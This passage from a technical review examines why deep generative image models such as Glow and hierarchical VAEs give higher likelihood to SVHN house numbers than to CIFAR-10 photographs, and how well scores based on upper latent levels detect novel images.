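The same arithmetic allows for the real gap of about 3,300 bits between house numbers and photographs. Probability is density times volume. A region a little under half as wide as another in each of 3,072 directions has about $2^{-3300}$ times its volume, so the model can give it an enormous density while using very little probability. Zhang and colleagues think a difference in volume is plausible because many more pixel combinations make a textured picture than a smooth one, though they admit it is hard to check.

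Maximum likelihood does little to remove such errors. It heavily penalises a model that gives real images too little probability, but hardly penalises one that gives a little probability to other images. Kirichenko and colleagues showed with a flow that the architecture does not make the error inevitable, and Zhang and colleagues later showed the same by retraining a PixelCNN++ to separate clothing from digits. Its AUROC on digits rose from 9.7% to 100%, while its average log-likelihood on held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The model had trained on the digits themselves, so the result does not show whether it could detect other kinds of novel images.

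The main alternative in 2021 was the typical-set explanation, proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). It holds that an image with unusually high density is as suspicious as one with low density. Zhang and colleagues object that this requires images of house numbers to be possible, though very rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. If the two distributions overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a less accurate model can detect novel images better than the exact one.

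They demonstrated the second consequence by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. They take this as evidence against the overlap assumption, but it is weak evidence, because several flows described earlier also detected novel images better when they fitted their training images worse.

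Another of their results is that, for almost any score computed from a single image, one can construct a source of foreign images on which the score does no better than chance. For example, suppose the familiar distribution is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the score is its density. The density depends only on distance from the centre, so moving every point to the diagonal at the same distance gives a different distribution with the same scores. Similarly, the final-scale score $c_3$ ignores $z_1$ and $z_2$, so it cannot detect novelty that appears only in those variables. One can therefore judge a score only against a stated family of novel images.

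### An exact density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh assume that the model estimates the density perfectly. An image is one way of recording a scene, and an invertible change to it loses no information. They propose that, given unlimited data, such a change should not alter which scenes a detector flags. Density fails this requirement because, by the change-of-variables formula, an invertible map $f$ of a single number $x$ divides the density by $|f'(x)|$, which lowers the density wherever $f$ spreads points apart.

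Suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. Large values are more common, so a detector that thresholds density would flag small values as novel. Recording $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead of $x$ divides the density by the derivative, $2x$ or $4x^3$, so the new densities are $1$ and $1/(2x^2)$.

| Point | Density when recorded as $x$ | As $x^2$ | As $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
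| $x = 0.8$ | 1.6 | 1 | 0.78 |

On the $x^2$ scale every point has the same density, and on the $x^4$ scale the detector flags large values. The chance that $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3 is 8% on all three scales, because changing the scale can change the density at a point but not the probability of a range of values.

Their first proposition extends this to any number of dimensions. Choose any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some fixed positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace that one with

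$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of the new coordinate is $p/s$, so the new density is $p$ divided by $p/s$, which is $s$. Changing a single coordinate can therefore produce any such ranking. A second proposition shows that even if the data must keep the same overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, some invertible map preserves that distribution and swaps the densities of two chosen points.

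The problem does not need a contrived map. Le Lan and Dinh built a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them in varied shades of black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. White pixels stand out to a person. But they fill a narrow range of values, so their density equals that of the black ones, and a density threshold would flag only the grey. (The printed weight for white pixels, $1001^{-3}$, would not make the densities equal, but $1/1001$ does.)

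Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value, a different description of the same colours. The conversion changed the photographs' scores by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. These shifts differ by up to 1.58 bits, more than the 1.07-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so switching the colour format could change some photographs from novel to familiar.

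The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters does not have this problem. Changing coordinates multiplies the density by a factor that does not involve the parameters, so the factor disappears from the gradient. Dauncey and colleagues build a novelty score from the gradient's size in each layer. Because the factor disappears, gradient training also does not depend on the coordinates, provided that the model represents the same distribution in both coordinate systems. This may be why a model can generate good images while its likelihoods remain poor novelty scores.

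A change of coordinates also leaves the ratio of two densities unaffected, because both change by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh prefer ratios for this reason and because they make the assumptions about novel images explicit. But the choice of coordinates can still matter when the reference density is constructed. Dauncey and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues corrupt their training images with uniformly random pixel values, and what counts as uniform depends on the scale. Using the density alone already amounts to using a uniform reference. Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always find coordinates in which the novel data are uniform too, but finding them would apparently require knowing how the novel data are distributed.

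### Whether house numbers are impossible or only improbable

Zhang and colleagues reply to Le Lan and Dinh that if images of house numbers have a true density of zero, no change of coordinates can raise it, because zero divided by any finite stretching factor is still zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes every density positive, and that trained models spread probability over the whole space anyway.

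The reply works for the true density but not for the scores that people compute. Flows give every image a positive density, so changes of coordinates can change how all of them rank. And as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out, if familiar and novel images never overlap, detection depends only on the boundary of the familiar region, not on how high the density is within it.

The change-of-coordinates argument does not fully explain why PixelCNN ranks house numbers above photographs. PixelCNN assigns probabilities, not densities, to whole images made of integers, and relabelling the images does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, though the way one rounds colours to integers is still a choice. Dependence on coordinates shows that density does not automatically measure novelty, but it cannot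 be the whole cause of the reversal.

### High density on a thin region

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) develop the idea of small volumes in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They argue that flows never generate images of house numbers, despite giving them high density, because the density there is high only on a very thin region. They measure this thinness by local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from an image while staying where the model puts its probability.

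They illustrate it with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The familiar cloud is a disc with width $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The foreign cloud is a needle with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it holds only a fraction $\delta$ of the probability. The needle is denser at its centre than the disc whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001\sigma$, it is about ten times as dense, though only one sample in a thousand comes from it. This also explains the one-way failure. If the foreign images spread over more dimensions than the familiar ones, they could have high density only by holding a lot of probability, and the model would then generate them.

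Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is small. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which the map from code to image stretches by more than a threshold, which they set from the training images. The AUROCs below come from a flow and a diffusion model.

| Trained on, tested against | Flow: likelihood | Flow: with dimension | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: with dimension |
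|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 39.1% | 65.5% | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Clothing, digits | 7.3% | 95.1% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The comparison is biased towards the new detector. Its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, which an operator could find only with access to novel images. One possible pair ignores dimension, so the detector's AUROC cannot fall below that of likelihood alone. The large gains on SVHN and digits are still hard to attribute to this advantage.

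Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, because flows also give foreign images higher likelihood than samples the flows generated themselves. A flow is by definition the exact density of its own samples, so this shows that an exact density can fail at detection. It does not show that the flow matches the training images everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires only a mismatch too small to notice in the average likelihood. The two accounts are similar in that both place the error in a region of tiny probability, and Kamkari and colleagues rely on the bias towards local features to explain why house numbers fall in it.

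Dimension has an advantage over density because smooth invertible maps do not change it. Its estimate can still change, since stretching an axis can push a direction across the threshold. The likelihood half of the test also still depends on the coordinates. *Resultant*, also from 2024, lists several of the competing explanations and calls the fundamental cause unresolved.

### The likelihood does not determine the final-scale score

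Changing the coordinates of the pixels does not affect $c_3$. If a flow receives colours in another format and converts them back at its input, only the first term, $c_1$, changes. But $c_3$ is the log-density of $h_2$, the 768 numbers that the second scale passes to the third, so the argument of Le Lan and Dinh applies to the coordinates of $h_2$ instead.

Take a trained flow, add an invertible map $g$ at the end of the second scale, acting on $h_2$, and add its inverse at the start of the third. The two maps cancel. Every image keeps its codes and its likelihood, and the flow generates the same pictures. But the third scale now receives $g(h_2)$, and by the chain rule

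$$c_2'(x) = c_2(x) + \log|\det g'(h_2)|, \qquad c_3'(x) = c_3(x) - \log|\det g'(h_2)|$$

If $g$ doubles every number, all the scores shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same, but the ranking can change if $g$ stretches some regions more than others.

In the one-coordinate construction of Le Lan and Dinh, suppose $s$ is one over the density of $h_2$, which is allowed if that density has an upper limit. Then $\log|\det g'|$ equals $2c_3$, and the new score is $-c_3$. The AUROC of 92.9% that Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained on SVHN would become 7.1%, with no change in the likelihood of any image. The likelihood $p(x)$ therefore does not determine $c_3$, and neither a better fit nor more data could identify the right version. Le Lan and Dinh state more generally that even a representation that holds only high-level information allows an arbitrary ranking by density.

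### The level-k ratio depends on the hierarchy

The likelihood ratio of Havtorn and colleagues is more robust. With many importance samples, it approaches the KL divergence of $r_k(z \mid x)$, which infers only the upper levels from the image, from the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$. An invertible change of variables within any level divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. A change of pixel coordinates also cancels because it shifts both of the bounds that the ratio compares by the same amount. A counterpart of $g$ therefore cannot change the score if it acts within a single level.

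The score depends on how the model divides its information between levels, and models with the same $p(x)$ can divide it differently. Suppose we take a two-level model and replace the conditional prior $p(z_1 \mid z_2)$ with its average over $z_2$. The distribution of $z_1$ stays the same, and so does $p(x)$, but $z_2$ no longer carries any information about the image, as in posterior collapse. The score at $k=1$ becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z_1)\,\|\,p(z_1 \mid x))$, which measures how far the whole prior is from the distribution of codes that fit this image. Now suppose instead that $z_2$ has the distribution $z_1$ had in the original model, and the lower level only copies $z_2$. This also leaves $p(x)$ unchanged, but with an accurate encoder the score is zero for every image, familiar or not.

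For example, suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time, and an image is nine times as likely under $z_1 = 1$ as under $z_1 = 0$. With an accurate encoder, the image scores 0.25 bits in this model, 0.74 bits in the collapsed version and zero in the copying version.

### Evidence that training settles on a useful hierarchy

Someone who scores by level can accept all of these derivations, because they show which hierarchies are possible, while the scores rely on the hierarchies that convolutional networks learn. Havtorn and colleagues claim only that object-level information "has a tendency" to settle in the top latent variables, which is an empirical claim about networks and images rather than about densities.

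Some evidence suggests that the division of the likelihood is not arbitrary. Swapping the last codes of two images in Glow also swapped their objects. The 92.9% AUROC on SVHN averages three training runs, and since no AUROC exceeds 100%, each run must have reached at least 78.7%. Arbitrary divisions would be unlikely to agree so well, although a flow pretrained on general images may have fixed the division before the runs began. Two groups also obtained nearly the same AUROC on SVHN from separately trained BIVA models.

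Other evidence shows that the tendency is fragile. Williamson and colleagues changed how well a hierarchical VAE detected novelty just by dividing the same number of latent dimensions differently among its levels, and some deep models encoded almost no information in their top levels.

A more direct test would compare flows trained on the same images from different starting points, a comparison that is still missing. If the flows ranked images by $c_3$ in nearly the same order, that would mean training determines the division in practice. One could also vary a design choice that barely affects the fit, such as the number of steps in each scale. If the AUROC then changed a lot while the likelihood did not, the freedom in $g$ would be a practical problem. A third test would keep the three scales but replace the convolutions with fully connected layers. If $c_3$ still detected novel images,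 convolution would not be the reason that the top level represents objects. Schirrmeister and colleagues built a fully connected Glow but reported only its full likelihood.

They also mention preliminary experiments that could avoid the problem for flows. They froze the first two scales of a Glow trained on general images and fine-tuned only the third on the familiar collection. The general and specialised flows then share the same $h_2$, so their first two terms are identical and the full likelihood ratio reduces to the difference between their $c_3$ terms. Any map $g$ adds the same amount to both terms, so its effect cancels. They call the results promising but give no figures. The method also needs a collection of general images, which using $c_3$ alone was meant to avoid.

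## Whether the scores detect novelty close to the training data

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in smoothness and framing as well as content, so a score can detect them without responding to their content. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in little except its classes. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small web pictures, and their images share a size and style, but their classes do not overlap. CIFAR-10 has horses, dogs and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has cattle, wolves and buses. Researchers designed the upper-level scores to respond to such differences in content, so this pair is the fairest test of them.

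Low-level statistics barely separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Under the Glow that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on Tiny Images, an average CIFAR-100 picture takes only about 60 more bits to encode than a CIFAR-10 one, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers is more than 3,000 bits. The full likelihood therefore fails here because it hardly orders the two collections at all, not because it reverses their order. A Glow fitted to CIFAR-10 detects CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 51.7%, close to chance.

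### The last scale helps a little

The next table splits that result by scale. The middle column uses one part of the CIFAR-10 flow's log-likelihood as the score. The last column subtracts the same part under the Tiny Images reference from that score.

| Part of the log-likelihood | Alone | Minus the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.7% | 66.8% |
| $c_1$ (16×16 grid) | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| $c_2$ (8×8 grid) | 53.5% | 56.3% |
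| $c_3$ (4×4 grid) | 60.0% | 66.1% |

The final-scale score $c_3$ is the best of the three parts, and the two finer scales are near chance. The last column supports the idea behind $c_3$ more strongly. Once the reference has removed generic statistics, the last scale alone reaches 66.1%, close to the full ratio's 66.8%, while the finer scales stay around 56%. On house numbers, the first scale's difference reached 84.6%, slightly above the last scale's 83.6%. Low-level differences are therefore enough to detect house numbers, but class differences show up mainly at the last scale, which is good evidence that a flow represents object-level content there.

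The effect is small, though. If the scores of familiar and novel images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs would catch about 10% of the CIFAR-100 pictures at an AUROC of 60.0%, and about 15% at the ratio's 66.8%. Flagging images at random would catch 5%. The 92.9% that $c_3$ reached on house numbers corresponds to catching about 67% of them.

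Some of the 60.0% may not reflect novelty. A score could rank images in the same order whichever dataset the model trained on. If such a score detects CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of $a$ when the model trained on CIFAR-10, it must detect CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of $100\% - a$ when the model trained on CIFAR-100, because the familiar and novel images have swapped roles. The two AUROCs add up to 100%, so only the excess over 100% shows that a score depends on what the model learned.

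For the full likelihood the two directions give 51.7% and 49.2%, a sum of 100.9%. Subtracting the size of a PNG file gives 57.3% and 44.1%, a sum of 101.4%, so nearly all of the apparent modest success at 57.3% comes from a fixed difference between the collections. The Tiny Images ratio gives 66.8% and 52.8%, a sum of 119.6%, so it does respond to the training data. Schirrmeister and colleagues did not report the plain $c_3$ in the reverse direction, so its 60.0% can't be checked this way. That figure also relies on outside pictures, because the flow was pretrained on Tiny Images.

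### Outlier images do most of the work

The scores rise sharply when Schirrmeister and colleagues add their outlier loss. This loss lowers the likelihood of Tiny Images relative to the reference while the flow trains on CIFAR-10. The table also includes the older margin loss.

| Score for CIFAR-100 | No outlier images | Margin loss | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 51.7% | 72.3% | 84.9% |
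| $c_3$ | 60.0% | 71.7% | 85.4% |
| Tiny Images ratio | 66.8% | 71.1% | 84.5% |

Without outlier images, replacing the full likelihood with $c_3$ adds 8.3 points. Adding outlier images without changing the score adds 33.2 points. Doing both adds 33.7, so $c_3$ adds only half a point once the flow has trained against outlier images. That is less than the 0.7-point standard deviation of $c_3$ over three training runs. With the margin loss, $c_3$ is slightly worse than the full likelihood. The headline figure of 85.4% is therefore evidence for outlier training and almost no evidence for using the upper levels.

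Tiny Images is also an unusually helpful set of outliers for this test, because CIFAR-100 came from it. Schirrmeister and colleagues say that, of the datasets they trained on, CIFAR-100 is the most similar to Tiny Images. Training against Tiny Images is therefore close to training against the kind of image the test treats as novel. Exact copies probably matter less, because a random million of the 80 million images would include only about 125 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, even if nobody had removed them.

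The same similarity may explain why the method does much worse when CIFAR-100 is the familiar collection. The outlier loss then lowers the likelihood of images much like those the flow should accept. With this loss, $c_3$ detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 61.9%, and the ratio reaches 59.8%. The classes probably also contribute, because CIFAR-100 contains leopards, wolves and pickup trucks, and a model that accepts all hundred classes is unlikely to flag cats, dogs and trucks as novel.

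Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested a flow trained on CIFAR-10 with the outlier loss on Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and it reached 90.7% with $c_3$. Tiny ImageNet is a less clean near-distribution test than the others. The plain likelihood of the Glow that Choi and colleagues trained already detected shrunken ImageNet pictures well, so low-level differences alone can separate such pictures from CIFAR-10. The two groups may have shrunk the photographs differently, though, and shrinking changes the local statistics that dominate a flow's likelihood.

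### What class labels add

Ren and colleagues had suggested that class labels might help a generative model detect novelty. Schirrmeister and colleagues tried this with Glow. They gave each of the ten classes its own Gaussian in the latent code, and for each class they treated pictures of the other nine as extra outliers. With these labels, $c_3$ rose from 85.4% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100, and from 61.9% to 67.0% in the reverse direction.

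They compared the flows with two classifiers that had also trained on outlier images. One learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from labels and was trained to make undecided predictions on the outliers, so the entropy of its predictions could serve as the novelty score. It reached 93.3% with CIFAR-100 as the novel data and 75.7% with the two datasets swapped. The other, a Wide-ResNet, learned only to tell CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, without class labels, and reached 89% and 70% on the same two tests.

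The second classifier is the more informative comparison because it had the same information as the unlabelled flows. It beat all of them in both directions, and slightly beat the flows that had labels. Modelling the density of the whole image therefore did not help on this pair. It did help on house numbers, where the unlabelled flow's ratio reached 98.6% and the Wide-ResNet 93%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, the figures were 82.2% and 73%. A flow trained against outliers seems to be better at detecting images that differ plainly from the familiar ones, while an ordinary classifier seems to be better at detecting new classes in the same style.

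The 93.3% comes from a method published in 2019, before Barkley and colleagues built detectors on large pretrained encoders. The best detectors of 2026 therefore probably outperform $c_3$ by more than the 2020 comparison suggests, although the pretraining data for such encoders may have included images of cattle and wolves.

### Hierarchical VAEs on the same pair

There is much less evidence for the level-$k$ likelihood ratio. Havtorn and colleagues used eight image collections, none of them CIFAR-100. In their main tables, Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on house numbers, scenes, flowers and two collections of faces, but not on CIFAR-100. *Resultant* includes both the ratio and the adaptive score as baselines and uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as familiar collections, but its main tables pair each with collections such as house numbers and faces, never with the other.

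Williamson and colleagues call a test near-distribution when the two datasets are hard to separate. Their examples of far novelty are Omniglot and notMNIST, whose characters are easy to tell from the familiar images, and they tested their CIFAR-10 models only on house numbers and celebrity faces. In all of these pairs, the datasets differ in source and style, so their conclusion that the division of latent dimensions matters most for near novelty does not extend to new classes in a familiar style.

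Bergamin and colleagues came closest to running the missing test. They trained several Glow and PixelCNN++ models, along with a hierarchical VAE with bottom-up inference that follows the design of Havtorn and colleagues, and tested all of them on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They compared only scores that apply to any generative model, so they left out the level-$k$ ratio, which needs a hierarchy. Two of their scores show what a single model can do on this pair without labels, outside images or a choice of level.

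The first, the typicality score, is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average for the training images. The second, the score statistic, uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Writing $g_j(x)$ for the component of that gradient that belongs to parameter $j$, and $I_j$ for the average of $g_j^2$ over the training images, it is

$$S(x) = \sum_j \frac{g_j(x)^2}{I_j}$$

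A high value means that fitting this image would pull the parameters in an unusual direction, or unusually hard. Bergamin and colleagues convert each score into a p-value, the share of familiar images with a score at least as extreme, and combine the two by Fisher's method:

$$F(x) = -2\left(\log p_{\text{typ}}(x) + \log p_{\text{score}}(x)\right)$$

If the two p-values are independent and the image is familiar, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so an operator can set a threshold without any novel images.

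On house numbers, the combined score worked fairly well for the hierarchical VAE, at 86.0%. On CIFAR-100, the best results were 59.4% for that model, 58.4% for Glow and 55.6% for PixelCNN++. Giving the detector pairs of images from the same source helped on tests with images far from the training data, but most CIFAR-100 results were still between 54% and 63%.

These results do not settle how well the level-$k$ ratio would detect novelty close to the training data, because the gradient and the likelihood depend on the whole model, including its lower levels. The ratio may miss a cow in a field if the model was trained on horses in fields. The two have much the same outline, colouring and texture, so the conditional priors should predict most of the cow's details. The ratio would rise only if the upper levels encoded the cow as latent values from which the priors predict those details poorly.

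Li and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs also suggest that the method is unlikely to separate classes as similar as wolves and dogs. Flowers and indoor or outdoor scenes lie largely outside CIFAR-10's classes of animals and vehicles, and the photographs come from other sources, so they ought to be easier to detect than CIFAR-100. Yet with the adaptive score, the informative model reached only 63.4% on flowers and 63.3% on scenes. The plain hierarchical VAE scored 45.2% and 40.1%, worse than chance.

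### Whether the comparison is fair

Researchers who work on unlabelled scores give reasons not to compare them directly with figures like 93.3%. Havtorn and colleagues sort detectors into those that use prior knowledge of the novel images, those that use class labels, and those that use neither. They compare their ratio directly only with the last group, and Li and colleagues adopt the same division. Ren and colleagues write that the lack of labels puts generative detectors at a slight disadvantage. Williamson and colleagues deliberately leave out classifiers because they want to improve hierarchical VAEs, not rank them against other detectors.

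The table puts the results from this pair side by side, with what each detector received.

| Detector | Outside images | Class labels | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 novel | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, full likelihood | Pretraining | No | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| Glow, combined p-values | None | No | 58.4% | – |
| Hierarchical VAE, best general score | None | No | 59.4% | – |
| Glow, $c_3$ | Pretraining | No | 60.0% | – |
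| Glow, Tiny Images ratio | Pretraining and reference | No | 66.8% | 52.8% |
| Glow, $c_3$ with outlier loss | Pretraining and outliers | No | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Glow, $c_3$ with outlier loss | Pretraining and outliers | Yes | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR against Tiny Images | Outliers | No | 89% | 70% |
| Classifier with outlier training | Outliers | Yes | 93.3% | 75.7% |

The reply has merit. CIFAR-10 puts many breeds of dog in one class, while a wolf counts as novel, and nothing in the unlabelled pictures shows where that boundary lies. A density model that assigns a wolf about the same likelihood as another dog is not obviously wrong. The best results on CIFAR-100 also depend on outliers drawn from the same source as CIFAR-100, which an operator facing unforeseen inputs would not have.

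But the table does not support the reply's point about labels. The Wide-ResNet still reached 89% without class labels, and adding labels to the outlier-trained flow gained less than three points. The unlabelled flows mainly lacked outlier images to train on. The reply also does not cover the use that first motivated this work, a classifier that should decline to label unfamiliar images. Anyone running such a classifier already has labels for its training images and has no reason to withhold them from the detector.

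Havtorn and colleagues also compare methods across their own groups, and write that their ratio outperforms all supervised approaches that use labels of the familiar images. But in their table, a label-based detector that measures distances between a classifier's features reaches 99.1% on house numbers, while the ratio reaches 89.1%.

The upper levels also show no clear advantage among detectors that use neither labels nor outlier training. $c_3$ scores 60.0%, while scores that ignore the levels reach 58.4% with a Glow and 59.4% with a hierarchical VAE. Bergamin and colleagues found that changing the optimiser used to train their Glow moved its score statistic on this pair from 56.9% to 58.0%, with no change in the AUROC of its likelihood. The lead of $c_3$ is only 0.6 to 1.6 points, which is too small to credit to the hierarchy when the models differ and one of them was pretrained on a million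 general pictures.

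## Whether the gains hold up

Upper-level scores have detected house numbers as novel, but the researchers already had the novel images when they chose which level to score, and an operator would not have them. Most of the published results also come from a single training run each and a few standard datasets.

### Choosing the level

Havtorn and colleagues computed the likelihood ratio $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ at every level $k$ but reported results only for the $k$ with the highest AUROC on each novel collection. The best $k$ varied even for a single model. Their clothing model did best with $k=1$ on MNIST digits, Japanese characters, notMNIST letters and inverted Omniglot characters, and with $k=2$ on the original Omniglot characters and both versions of the toy photographs. Without results for the other levels, readers can't tell how much worse detection would be with $k$ fixed in advance.

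Using the wrong level can weaken the ranking or even reverse it, as the average scores of their two CIFAR-10 models showed at $k=1$. The table compares those scores with the ones for $k=3$, in bits per dimension.

| Level | Plain model: CIFAR-10 | Plain model: SVHN | BIVA: CIFAR-10 | BIVA: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 14.1 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| $k=2$ | 50.6 | 61.4 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| $k=3$ | 72.0 | 91.3 | 33.8 | 56.7 |

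An operator who has only familiar images has only the two CIFAR-10 columns, and cannot tell from them that $k=1$ is the bad level. Knowing the averages for the novel images would not be enough to choose $k$ either, because the gap is widest at $k=3$ in both models, but $k=2$ gave the best AUROC in both.

(The main text of the paper gives the plain colour model four levels, while the appendix describes three. If there are three, the score at $k=3$ infers nothing from the image and compares it with random pictures from the model.)

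Copying the level $k$ from published work is unreliable. Havtorn and colleagues' BIVA worked best at $k=2$, but a separate group that repeated the experiment used $k=9$ to get nearly the same AUROC.

### A rule that needs no novel images

For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues instead propose computing the score at every $k$ for held-out familiar images and keeping the results as reference distributions. A new image counts as novel if its score differs significantly from the reference at any level. If several levels differ, the procedure uses the one with the largest difference. They suggest that choosing $k$ separately for each image might do slightly better than their published figures, but those figures all use one $k$ per collection, so the per-image rule is untested.

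Under this rule, each extra level gives a familiar image another chance to be wrongly flagged, which the suggestion leaves out. Suppose each level on its own wrongly flags 5% of familiar images. A four-level model has three scores to check and a ten-level model has nine, so if the levels erred independently, the rule would flag 14% of familiar images with four levels and 37% with ten. Scores at neighbouring levels probably rise and fall together, which would make the true rates lower, but still above 5%.

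To guarantee an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%, an operator could allow each of the nine levels only 0.56%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best single level of the BIVA, with its AUROC of 89.1%, catches about 54% of the house numbers at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 21% at 0.56%. A rule that flags an image when any level does would catch at least 21%, since the other levels would catch some that this one misses, but it could easily do worse than the published AUROC suggests.

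Read literally, the rule also flags unusually low scores. That might make detection work at $k=1$, where the plain model gives the house numbers about half the score it gives the photographs. The published AUROCs treat only high scores as signs of novelty, so they can't show whether this helps.

### The adaptive score as a reply

Li and colleagues call choosing $k$ on novel test images "cherry picking" and consider it unreasonable for a method that is supposed to know nothing about them. In their own three-level model, choosing $k=1$ instead of $k=2$ lowers AUROC on house numbers by about 25 points. At a threshold that catches 80% of the house numbers, it raises the share of photographs wrongly flagged from 11% to 62%.

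Li and colleagues' adaptive score, a weighted sum over all the levels, came within 0.4 points of the better choice, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. But it still requires choosing how to define the weights. They note that there are many ways to do this, and they tested only one, based on the reconstruction likelihood.

The trade-off looks worse on grey-scale images. With the adaptive score, a plain hierarchical VAE trained on clothing detected Japanese characters with an AUROC of 86.4% and notMNIST letters with 85.3%. Havtorn and colleagues had reported 97.4% and 99.8% for their plain model at its best level. The two models divide their latent numbers differently, so the score may not account for the whole difference. The informative model, in which every level is trained to rebuild the image, reached 95.0% and 99.7% with the adaptive score.

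Using a file compressor avoids having to choose a level. Havtorn and colleagues applied the complexity score of Serrà and colleagues, which corrects the likelihood by the image's compressed size, to their plain model. The score detected house numbers with an AUROC of 83.3%, slightly above the 81.1% that the ratio reached at its best level. However, the operator then has to choose a compressor, and that choice made a large difference in the experiments of Serrà and colleagues.

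### Choosing the layout, and training it again

Williamson and colleagues also relied on the novel collections, in their case to choose the sizes of the levels. Their supplement is still the most useful evidence on robustness, because it gives a mean AUROC and a standard deviation for every layout. The table shows these figures for models trained on CIFAR-10. The five layouts without a ratio $r$ are the controls.

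| Sizes of $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ | SVHN | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| 170, 43, 11 ($r=0.25$) | 88.0 ± 5.9% | 96.5 ± 1.3% |
| 128, 64, 32 ($r=0.5$) | 87.3 ± 12.7% | 93.1 ± 1.4% |
| 91, 42, 91 | 87.1 ± 1.4% | 82.3 ± 1.9% |
| 97, 73, 54 ($r=0.75$) | 84.6 ± 8.5% | 85.8 ± 4.8% |
| 70, 77, 77 | 68.2 ± 32.2% | 85.1 ± 10.7% |
| 56, 112, 56 | 57.4 ± 23.4% | 82.8 ± 10.6% |
| 202, 20, 2 ($r=0.1$) | 31.0 ± 3.3% | 70.4 ± 1.7% |
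| 42, 91, 91 | 28.7 ± 2.1% | 73.3 ± 1.2% |
| 56, 80, 98 | 26.3 ± 1.3% | 76.4 ± 4.8% |

All of these scores use $k=2$, the level that worked for Havtorn and colleagues. In three of the nine layouts, the house numbers again look more familiar than the photographs. In two more, the results vary so much between runs that some runs were probably reversed too. So $k=2$ is a good choice only with certain layouts.

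The table allows a fairer test of the selection than Williamson and colleagues ran, in which the layout is chosen using one novel collection and judged on the other. The layout 170, 43, 11 is best on both collections, which supports their claim that a good layout carries over. The evidence is weaker when SVHN is used to choose, because the top three layouts there are within a point of each other. Slightly different training runs could have led to choosing 91, 42, 91, which is 14 points worse on faces. Since that control layout nearly ties for first place on SVHN, the table also gives little reason to think that tuning $r$ helps on house numbers.

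The second row uses the same layout as Havtorn and colleagues, so it amounts to an independent reproduction. Its average of 87.3% is consistent with their 81.1%, but the spread of 12.7 points is more important. Williamson and colleagues tested on 10,000 images per collection, which gives a sampling error of only about a quarter of a point for an AUROC near 87%. Nearly all the spread must therefore come from differences between training runs. For example, runs of 73%, 94% and 95% would give about this average and spread.

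Several published improvements on house numbers are no larger than that. They include the eight points Havtorn and colleagues gained by moving from the plain model to BIVA, and the seven-point gap between Li and colleagues' informative model and the best conventionally trained one. Each difference could be real, but a single run per model can't establish it. Cui and Han used a different score in their work on the 30-level NVAE, so it doesn't test whether the ratio improves in larger models.

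Researchers rarely repeat the training, probably because it takes so long. Williamson and colleagues needed more than 200 hours on one graphics processor for each colour model, so training all nine layouts once takes about 75 days on one processor.

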